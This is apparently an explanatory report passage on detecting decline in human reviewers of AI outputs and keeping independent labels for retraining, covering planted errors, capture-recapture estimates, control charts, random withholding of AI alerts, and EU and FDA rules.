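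Dividing the rejection rate by the catch rate can overestimate the share of dangerous requests, as the same figures show. If real users also caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and every rejection were a catch, then the 3% rejection rate would imply that 3%/0.136, or 22%, of Claude Code's requests were dangerous, which isn't believable. Users presumably reject many harmless commands because they wanted something else.

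A developer therefore needs to plant known correct outputs too, to measure the share r of right outputs that reviewers reject. The total rejection rate is R = es + (1 − e)r, so

e = (R − r) / (s − r).

If R is 3%, s is 0.3 and r is 1%, the model's error rate is 6.9% instead of 10%.

### When planted errors are too easy

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones. The estimated error rate is then 5%, half the true figure, and the estimated contamination rate is 2.1% instead of 7.2%. The estimates can be even less accurate if reviewers lose skill on hard cases first, because they may still catch 80% of blatant planted errors while missing more and more subtle real ones. Dividing the 3% of outputs they flag by 0.8 gives an estimated error rate of 3.75%, so the test would support the wrong explanation.

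In experiments with AI reviewers, the share of planted errors caught depended heavily on which errors were planted. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and found that almost every system caught more of the blatant ones than the subtle ones. One system caught 53% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 9% of the citation errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and individual systems caught between 30 and 71. Every system missed the same seven, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A test that plants errors only by changing what is on the page would include no errors of this kind.

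A developer can make the test more realistic by copying the AI's actual failures. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepFact* for research reports written by AI. They listed mistakes that models had made in a pilot study, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification, and edited genuine sentences to contain them. PhD-level specialists then checked claims in their own fields, a quarter of which were hidden tests. They judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Four fifths of the hidden claims were wrong, so if the score depended only on telling right from wrong, the specialists caught between 51% and 76% of the wrong claims, depending on how many correct ones they rejected.

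Planting errors can also change the reviewer behaviour it is supposed to measure. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are already wrong, adding 100 more wrong outputs raises their share from 10% to 18%, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Lijo found a similar tendency in an AI reviewer, which checked more at higher error rates. When he truthfully told it that 2% of the drafts contained an error, it checked nothing three times out of four. Planting only 10 errors raises the share to 10.9%, but the developer then needs ten such batches to collect 100 results. Pistillo and colleagues add that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the measured catch rate is probably higher than the catch rate in ordinary review.

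Records of what reviewers do are easier to collect but can't replace the test. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the hidden fault in 35 of 71 cases, but they fixed it in only 28.

### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who check the same outputs separately can provide an estimate without any planted errors. Suppose Ana finds 60 errors, Ben finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. Ana found 30 of Ben's 50, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the errors, there must be 100 in total. With a and b for the two counts and c for the overlap, the estimate is

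total errors ≈ ab / c,

which Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes to the mathematician George Pólya. Ana and Ben found 80 different errors between them, so about 20 got past both. The company has to record which errors each person found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes how to manage with separate totals from many inspections, but the estimates are less precise.

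The method assumes that Ana is no more likely to find an error if Ben found it. If some errors are hard for both of them, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks. Throughout the table, there are 100 errors, of which Ana finds 60 and Ben finds 50.

| Errors both found | Correlation between their catches | Estimated total | Estimated number both missed | Number both really missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
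| 30 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 75 | 5 | 30 |
| 45 | 0.61 | 67 | 2 | 35 |

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, and about 0.61 between two models' errors.

Anthropic's experiment lets us compare the formula's estimate with a known total. Its testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, its automatic check caught 937, and both caught 137. The formula gives 143 × 937/137, or about 978. That is close to the total, but it implies that about 35 commands got past both, when 110 did. The estimate of missed commands was this far off even though the correlation between the two sets of catches was only about 0.09.

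The estimate is least reliable when both reviewers have lost the same skill. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80 of 100 errors independently. 64 of those are caught by both, and the formula correctly gives 100. Later, neither can recognise 60 of the 100 errors, but each still catches 80% of the other 40. They find 32 each, with about 26 in common, and the estimate drops to 40. The AI seems to make 60% fewer errors, although it hasn't changed.

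Wrongly rejected outputs push the estimate up instead. If Ana and Ben each also reject 10 correct outputs, with no overlap, the formula gives 70 × 60/30, or 140. Ecologists have the same problem when they count animals by recapture, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains. A mistake in genetic identification creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, so the population looks too large.

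Two AI reviewers would be cheaper, but their shared errors would make the estimate too low. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), frontier models from two companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items and agreed with each other far more than with either human annotator.

### Repeating unchanged items

A company can also put old outputs back into the review queue. If reviewers rejected 80 of 1,000 outputs last year and reject only 30 of the same 1,000 now, the reviewers must have changed. If they still reject about 80, any fall in the overall rejection rate comes from the newer outputs.

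These 1,000 control items take less work to prepare than planted errors because nobody has to know which ones are wrong. But they show only that reviewers changed, not whether they lost skill, became more lenient or realised that some of last year's rejections were mistakes. Repeating only the 80 rejected outputs would save time but create a false impression of decline. Even if all 80 were wrong, reviewers with an unchanged catch rate of 80% might reject only about 64 of them the second time, because some of the original catches were luck.

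In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used a control item to test whether an AI had improved. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one idea from a published paper on a scale from 0 to 10. They then tuned an AI evaluator to match these ratings and had it choose six ideas for a second round, typically about three weeks later. The published idea stayed the same, and the raters didn't know it would come back.

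The AI's ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the control, an unchanged human idea, rose by 0.44 points. After subtracting each person's change on the control, Zhang and colleagues found a difference of −0.16 points for the AI's ideas (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). Almost half of the AI's ideas appeared in both rounds. Among those that didn't, the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain was 0.12, also indistinguishable from zero.

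The paper's title overstates this result. The rise in the control idea's rating was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the study doesn't establish that the researchers' standards drifted upwards. It shows that the AI's apparent gain was no larger than a change that could have come from the raters. Raters may also find an idea more appealing the second time they see it.

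One control item per person is too few. Given the variation in these ratings, a study would need about 200 participants to reliably detect a rise of 0.44 points, and one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that their view had changed. Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items every time a developer updates the system, and note that several per person would give better estimates.

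### Old test sets

Labels made before the AI was in use provide a fixed standard for checking both the model and its reviewers. Suppose doctors labelled 1,000 scans before their hospital adopted any AI. If the model and the doctors each used to match 95% of those labels and now match only 85%, while still agreeing with each other, they have probably drifted together.

The other possibility is that the labels are out of date. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes how new treatment guidelines or an event such as the COVID-19 pandemic can change the relationship between a patient's data and the outcome. A label that was right in 2019 may be wrong now, in which case a good model should give a different answer.

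Labels also become less useful as models improve. Suppose a random 5% of the old yes-or-no labels are wrong. A model with a 10% error rate disagrees with 14% of the labels, and most of these disagreements are the model's mistakes. If its error rate falls to 2%, it disagrees with 6.8% of the labels, and the label is wrong in 72% of those cases. A developer who trained the model to match the labels on these items would mostly make it worse.

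Old tests also miss new kinds of work, and a model may have seen a public test during training. A company can make a test last longer by keeping some items private and having people recheck the labels, but that again requires people who know the answers.

### Charts that add up small changes

Results from all these checks vary by chance, so a slow decline is easy to miss. Feng and colleagues recommend control charts, which hospitals already use for quality control. These plot a measurement over time and signal when it leaves its normal range. One type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, adds up small deviations, so a lasting change shows even if no single result looks unusual.

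Suppose a developer plants 20 errors a week, and reviewers normally miss four. Each week, the chart adds the number of misses minus five to a running total, which never falls below zero, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds eight. Subtracting five instead of four allows for chance. If the catch rate drops from 80% to 65%, reviewers miss about seven a week. Even at the normal catch rate, they would miss seven or more about one week in eleven, so a single bad week is weak evidence of a drop. But at 65%, the total rises by about two a week and triggers an alarm after about five weeks.

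Monitoring a clinical model is harder, because treatment can prevent the event that the model predicted. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) suggests following only untreated patients, whose outcomes the prediction hasn't changed. These patients mostly have low predicted risks, so the overall share of wrong predictions would be misleading. The paper instead checks whether outcomes match predictions among patients with the same predicted risk. If the model gives some untreated patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them should have the event. Unlike AUC, this check can reveal that the model overestimates everyone's risk.

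Their version of CUSUM adds up the gaps between each patient's outcome and the outcome expected from the model's earlier performance. At every step it uses the starting date that gives the largest total, since nobody knows when a change might have begun. It then compares that total with a limit calculated from simulated outcomes in which nothing changed.

Feng and colleagues prove that ignoring treated patients is safe if doctors choose whom to treat using only the prediction and other recorded facts the chart accounts for. It can also be safe when doctors use unrecorded signs, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. For example, doctors may treat the patients who look most ill, so untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% have a true risk of 15%. If everyone's risk later rises by ten points, the untreated group's risk rises to 25%, and the chart measures the change correctly.

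That condition could fail if doctors get worse at recognising who looks ill. They would leave more sick patients untreated, and the event rate in the untreated group might rise from 15% to 19%. The chart could then raise an alarm about the model when only the doctors have changed.

Relying on the AI can also delay a drift alarm. In simulations where the model had become inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients, doctors who trusted it more treated more of those patients, which left fewer untreated cases to reveal the problem.

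Continual retraining also delays alarms, sometimes because it has already corrected the model. Feng and colleagues describe monitoring and updating as a "competition". After a small change in the simulated patients, retraining corrected the model quickly and greatly extended the time before an alarm, but after a large change it was too slow to make much difference.

They also applied the method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using records from the University of California, San Francisco. A version they never retrained set off an alarm in late 2020. By then the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery. A continually retrained version set off no alarm, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. However, they began monitoring the retrained version in October 2020, about ten months later than the other,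 so the two versions weren't tested over the same period.

The absence of an alarm is informative here because nausea doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion of the model. If the recorded outcome is a reviewer's verdict, retraining keeps fitting the model to the reviewer, so a chart that compares the two may never raise an alarm, however far both have drifted. In an earlier version of the paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) also warn developers to keep the data for updating a model separate from the data for monitoring it.

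### Who can still supply the right answers

Planted errors and old test sets both require someone who knows the right answer, and *DeepFact* shows that having published research in the field isn't always enough. Models have also overtaken experts on some tests. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), experts scored 65% and the best model scored 39% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, when researchers created it in late 2023. The leading models passed the experts within about a year. When an expert and a model disagree on such questions, the expert is more likely to be wrong, so new expert labels have the same weakness as old ones.

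Checking a model against real outcomes doesn't depend on reviewers' expertise, but the outcomes can take years to appear. A hospital that waits to see whether patients develop a second cancer may retrain its model many times before finding out.

Planting an error is easier than finding one. Huang and colleagues only had to confirm that their own edit had made a sentence wrong, which took far less knowledge than checking an unfamiliar claim. Reviewers who have lost some skill could probably still plant errors this way, but only errors they can think of.

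Experts may also be better at settling disputes than at labelling from scratch. In *DeepFact*, an AI checked each claim independently and submitted its evidence when it disagreed with the existing label. An expert then decided whether to change the label. Over four rounds with increasingly capable AI systems, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%.

This is a large improvement, and it suggests that scarce expertise is more useful when an AI finds the doubtful cases. But when the expert and the AI make the same error, no dispute arises. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) recommends concentrating expert effort on difficult cases, identified by disagreement between models, which also misses errors that the models share. To find joint drift, experts would also need to check a random sample of cases on which everyone agrees, even though most of those labels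 will be right. They would have to do this without seeing the AI's answer, because anchoring on it could hide the drift again.

### Whether the AI can detect its reviewer's decline

An AI that is better than its reviewer can sometimes detect the reviewer's mistakes. In the Claude Code experiment, the automatic check blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check had allowed. A check like this could warn a company when a user starts approving commands that the check would have blocked. But in ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which commands are dangerous, so someone still has to decide whether the user or the check was wrong.

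A model is much worse at judging a reviewer when it has been trained on that reviewer's verdicts. If a doctor starts accepting a wrong dose and the model learns from those approvals, both will accept it. The model might detect that the doctor now approves notes in five seconds instead of fifty, but an expert who has learned to work faster would show the same change.

A copy of the model saved before the decline began would not have learned the newer mistakes. The developer could have it check current outputs and compare its verdicts with the reviewer's. If agreement has fallen from 95% of outputs to 85%, the reviewer may have got worse, or may have learned something that wasn't in the old copy's training. The developer could plant errors in the reviewer's queue to help determine which.

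## Keeping independent labels in the training data

Planted errors and old test sets can show that reviewers' labels have got worse, but they don't provide better labels for training. A developer also needs a steady supply of reference data, which becomes harder to get as more of the work passes through the AI.

### Recording the reviewer's answer first

One solution is to have the reviewer answer before seeing the AI's answer. The software locks the reviewer's answer, then shows the AI's. The reviewer can then submit a revised answer, and the developer stores both versions. The patient or customer gets the revised answer, and the developer uses the first one as reference data.

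Duolingo's annotators worked in roughly this order. Gao and colleagues used the model's answers only afterwards, partly to find disagreements for a senior expert to review. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Without that rule, the expert could have replaced annotators' labels with the model's. The model still influenced which sentences the annotators saw, because the team picked about twice as many sentences where the model and the old labels disagreed as sentences where they agreed. A developer who trained on these sentences without adjusting for the selection could misjudge how common each label is, even if every label were independent.

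In EduPanel, experts scored before seeing the AI's scores, and they rarely moved their ratings towards a planted error afterwards. This is some evidence that the order helps, but no group saw the AI's scores first, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order contributed.

The main drawback of having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer is the extra time. Suppose checking an AI's answer takes 15 seconds and working one out takes 60 (both figures are invented). Doing both takes 75 seconds per case, which removes most of the reason for having the AI. If the developer requires reviewers to answer first in a random 10% of cases, the average rises only from 15 seconds to 21. For long outputs, the reviewer could record only the important parts first. For example, a doctor might enter the diagnosis and the doses before seeing a drafted discharge summary.

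The method fails if the first answer isn't a real attempt. Reviewers who know they can revise may enter a careless guess, and those who work unsupervised can ask a chatbot. Paying reviewers for the accuracy of their first answers would discourage guessing but might encourage them to use chatbots.

### Withholding the AI at random

Even if a doctor records an opinion before seeing the alert, the alert can still affect the patient's outcome, because the doctor may act on it afterward. A hospital can learn what happens without the alert by withholding it in a small random share of cases.

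In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) trained three models to predict whether common blood tests would give abnormal results. Using Stanford patient records, they simulated software that advised doctors not to order a test when the result was predictable. If doctors follow this advice, the easy cases disappear from the records and only the hard ones remain to test the model on. In the simulation, the models' measured AUC was up to 20% too low, although the models hadn't changed.

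In the proposed remedy, the software withholds its advice at random with a known probability p. The doctor then orders the test as usual, and the result counts 1/p times in the calculation, to stand in for similar tests that nobody ordered. If p is 5%, each result counts 20 times. On average, the weighted AUC matched the true AUC at every setting the researchers tried. They ignored tests that doctors ordered against the software's advice, because doctors may do this for reasons missing from the records.

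The study used its weights to correct a measure of performance and didn't retrain the models, but a developer could apply the same weights in training. Suppose a model raises alerts for 1,000 patients, each with a 30% risk of deteriorating under usual care, and the hospital withholds 100 of the alerts. About 30 of the 100 patients whose alerts were withheld deteriorate. The developer leaves out the 900 patients whose doctors saw an alert and counts the other 100 ten times each, which gives the right risk on average. Removing every patient who triggered an alert, as some of the clinical studies did, would leave no new information about such patients.

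The estimate is noisy because counting a patient ten times adds no information about other patients. With 30 deteriorations among 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 40%. If the hospital had only 100 alerts and withheld 10, three deteriorations among those 10 would give an interval from 11% to 60%. Corbin and colleagues also found that their estimates varied more as p got smaller.

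Withholding alerts can also affect care. If doctors have learned to take the absence of an alert as reassurance, patients whose alerts are withheld may get less attention than they would have had before the hospital bought the AI. More of them would then deteriorate, and the next model would overestimate the risk. The software could display "no prediction available" instead, although some doctors might take extra care when they see it.

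A hospital that can't randomise has to rely on assumptions. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows that the hospital can't estimate the risk without the AI solely from records collected while the AI was in use. It can correct for the AI's effect if it has measured the right extra variables, such as the treatment each patient received, both with and without the AI.

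For example, suppose 40% of untreated patients with certain symptoms deteriorate, compared with 10% of treated patients. Doctors treated 20% of these patients before the AI arrived and now treat 80%. The risk in the latest records is 16%, but applying the old treatment rate gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40%, or 34%. The 34% estimate is correct only if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded symptoms are otherwise alike, which is doubtful when doctors can see who looks ill.

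### The ethical objection

Withholding an alert means not using a tool that the hospital believes helps patients. In the example above, if alerts prevent 10% of the deteriorations they predict, as the Toronto team estimated for CHARTwatch, withholding 100 alerts leads to about three preventable deteriorations. Boeken and colleagues note that randomised trials of such systems can be unfeasible or unethical.

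A common defence of randomised trials is that nobody yet knows whether the treatment works. This is reasonable for a new AI system, but less so once the hospital has good evidence that the system saves lives. A hospital that wants to keep collecting outcomes unaffected by the system can't rely on this defence for long.

Another reply is that a model retrained on distorted records may harm many future patients, for example by learning that a dangerous condition is mild. That harm could well exceed three deteriorations. But preventing it this way means today's patients bear a risk for the benefit of others, and medical researchers normally need independent oversight, and often consent, to impose such a risk.

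The hospital can reduce the harm by choosing carefully where to withhold advice. Corbin and colleagues chose a case where withholding it leads, at worst, to an unnecessary blood test. The hospital can also vary the probability of withholding, as long as it knows each probability and none is zero. For example, it might withhold 20% of its alerts about minor problems and 2% of those about life-threatening ones. Its estimates would then be noisier for patients with life-threatening problems, where accuracy matters most.

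When the label is an opinion, such as the reading of a scan, a second doctor can read the scan without AI while the patient's own doctor uses it, so nobody loses a helpful tool. The hospital pays only for the extra reading. This largely answers the objection for diagnoses, but when the label is an outcome that depends on treatment, the hospital still has to weigh the value of the data against the harm of withholding the AI.

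### When unaided reviewers have lost skill

Both methods depend on people who can still do the work without the AI. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers working without it used to be wrong 5% of the time. If the reviewers' unaided error rate rises to 20%, their labels are worse than the AI's, and counting each label ten times gives their mistakes more influence. If the Polish doctors' adenoma detection fell because they missed more growths, a model trained on their later unaided examinations would have learned from those misses.

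Labels collected by randomly withholding the AI's help may still not be independent of the AI. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, people who had been helped by a biased AI kept making its errors after the help stopped. The labels therefore reflect what reviewers would do without the AI today, which may differ from what they did before they used it.

Unaided cases also give reviewers practice, but a small share of them may not be enough to maintain their skill. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, doing 20% of tasks alone fell far short of preserving full capability. A developer should therefore plant errors in the unaided work too. If reviewers catch fewer of these errors over time, the developer could buy labels from people who don't use the AI in their daily work.

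### Recording who or what produced each label

A developer can't use any of these methods without knowing which labels are independent. Each record therefore needs to include:

- who or what produced the label, with the version of any AI model involved
- whether the reviewer had seen the AI's answer, and when
- the reviewer's first and final answers
- whether the software withheld the AI at random, and with what probability

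Storing these details is easy, but collecting them is harder when one company makes the AI and another makes the record system. The details also have to stay attached to a label when somebody reuses it. Suppose a doctor accepts an AI's mistaken diagnosis of asthma in March, and in June a colleague working without AI copies "asthma" from the patient's history. The June entry will look independent unless it includes the details from March.

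A tag identifies who submitted a label but may not show where the answer came from. A contractor who pastes in a chatbot's answer still appears as a human source. Vaid and colleagues found that even accurate tags don't fully repair the data on their own.

### Weighting labels by catch rate

A developer that has planted errors for each reviewer separately can give more weight to the labels of reviewers who catch more of them. If two reviewers with catch rates of 0.8 and 0.3 each check 1,000 outputs from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, 20 of the first reviewer's 920 approvals are wrong, compared with 70 of the second reviewer's 970.

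| Weight for each approval | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Probability that the approved output is right | 0.98 | 0.93 | 4.7% |
| Catch rate | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.6% |
| First reviewer only | 1 | 0 | 2.2% |

Weighting each output by the probability that it is right hardly helps, because most of what even a poor reviewer approves is right. The steeper weights work better but waste more correct examples.

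Weighting helps more when several people judge the same item. If their errors are independent, the best weight for a yes-or-no judgment is the natural logarithm of the odds that the reviewer is right. The weight is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one skilled reviewer outweighs five weak ones who disagree with her. But if every reviewer has lost the same skill, no set of weights can recover the right answer.

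Measuring skill this way takes a lot of work. A reviewer may be excellent on routine cases and poor on rare ones, so an accurate weight needs a separate catch rate for each kind of case. Testing one reviewer with 100 planted errors in each of ten areas takes 1,000 errors, and the results go out of date as the reviewer's skill changes. Low weights can also remove information that nobody else has. If the only clinician who sees a rare disease gets a low weight, the next model learns less about that disease.

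There is little evidence for this method. Singh and colleagues propose a related scheme for clinicians but report no results from it. Checking professional qualifications is easier than measuring a catch rate, but DeepFact showed that qualifications are an unreliable substitute.

### Waiting for outcomes

Sometimes a developer can avoid relying on reviewers' opinions by waiting to train on new examples until the result is known. If a radiologist and an AI agree that a scan is clear, the developer waits until later scans show whether they were right before adding the example to the training data.

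Retraining too soon can also introduce bias. Suppose 10% of patients develop a disease within two years, half of them in the first six months. A developer who retrains after six months and counts everyone else as healthy trains the model to predict a 5% risk. Even after the full two years, some outcomes will be missing because some patients never come back. Corbin and colleagues point out that if a model predicts better for the patients who do return, tests on those patients will overstate its accuracy.

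While the developer waits, users have an older model. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, provide some evidence on how this affects predictions. They used data from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks would bring repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. Retraining on all past data gave the best and most stable results. Retraining on a random sample of past data, about the size of one new batch, worked about as well. Training only on the latest batch made accuracy fluctuate more and widened the gaps between groups of patients. Never retraining was generally worse than using all the data, but it wasn't always the worst choice.

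This suggests that a delay needn't do much harm, at least in a field that changes slowly. But the study did not test waiting for outcomes, and its labels came from glucose monitors within a week. Delay would do much more harm to a product like Cursor's Composer, which the company may update every five hours.

Waiting also doesn't remove the AI's influence on treatment. If an alert saved a patient, the record will show a good outcome however long the developer waits. The hospital still needs to withhold some alerts at random or use a correction like the one Boeken and colleagues describe.

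### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must build these systems to remove, or at least minimise, the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs, and they must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

The duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, including many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission can limit how Article 15 applies to these products if their own laws protect people equally well. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly,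 but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 15 doesn't define "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether the duty covers a supplier that retrains a model in-house and releases it as a new version. It also doesn't mention reviewers. If a doctor accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis and the developer trains on it, a biased output has plainly influenced later input. It is less clear whether this is true if the AI only weakened the doctor's skill and she then made her own mistake. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness rules more generally.

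Other parts of the Act require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. Under the 2026 amendments, companies must also support their staff's AI literacy, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Neither duty requires measuring a reviewer's catch rate, or checking it again after the reviewer has worked with the AI for years.

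The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after release, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. It could use the template to ask developers for reviewers' catch rates and the share of training labels that the AI influenced.

### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with retraining through predetermined change control plans. In a plan, a manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make to a medical device, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application each time. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), makes recommendations that don't bind manufacturers. The FDA issued it on 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*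 (Yoo, 2025).

The version it replaced, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), covers devices that update automatically and devices that people retrain. It recommends keeping test data separate from training data and comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. This makes a series of small losses easier to notice, provided the test labels are sound.

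Some of the FDA's questions are directly relevant to independent labels. If clinicians supply the correct answers, the FDA asks how many took part, what their qualifications were, what data they received and how the manufacturer settled disagreements. A full answer would show whether the clinicians had seen the AI's output. The FDA also asks whether the standard for correct answers has changed since the device was first authorised. The answer could show that a manufacturer used independent experts for its first application but now trains on doctors' routine approvals.

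These questions ask for clinicians' qualifications, not their measured catch rates. A panel could have the same number of doctors with the same qualifications in 2030 as in 2026 and still be much worse at the task.

The FDA also asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that a device reflects current patients and practice. That is sensible when medicine changes, but the older data may contain the only labels made before doctors used the AI. A manufacturer could update its training data, keep those labels as a separate test set, and record which ones medical progress has made obsolete.
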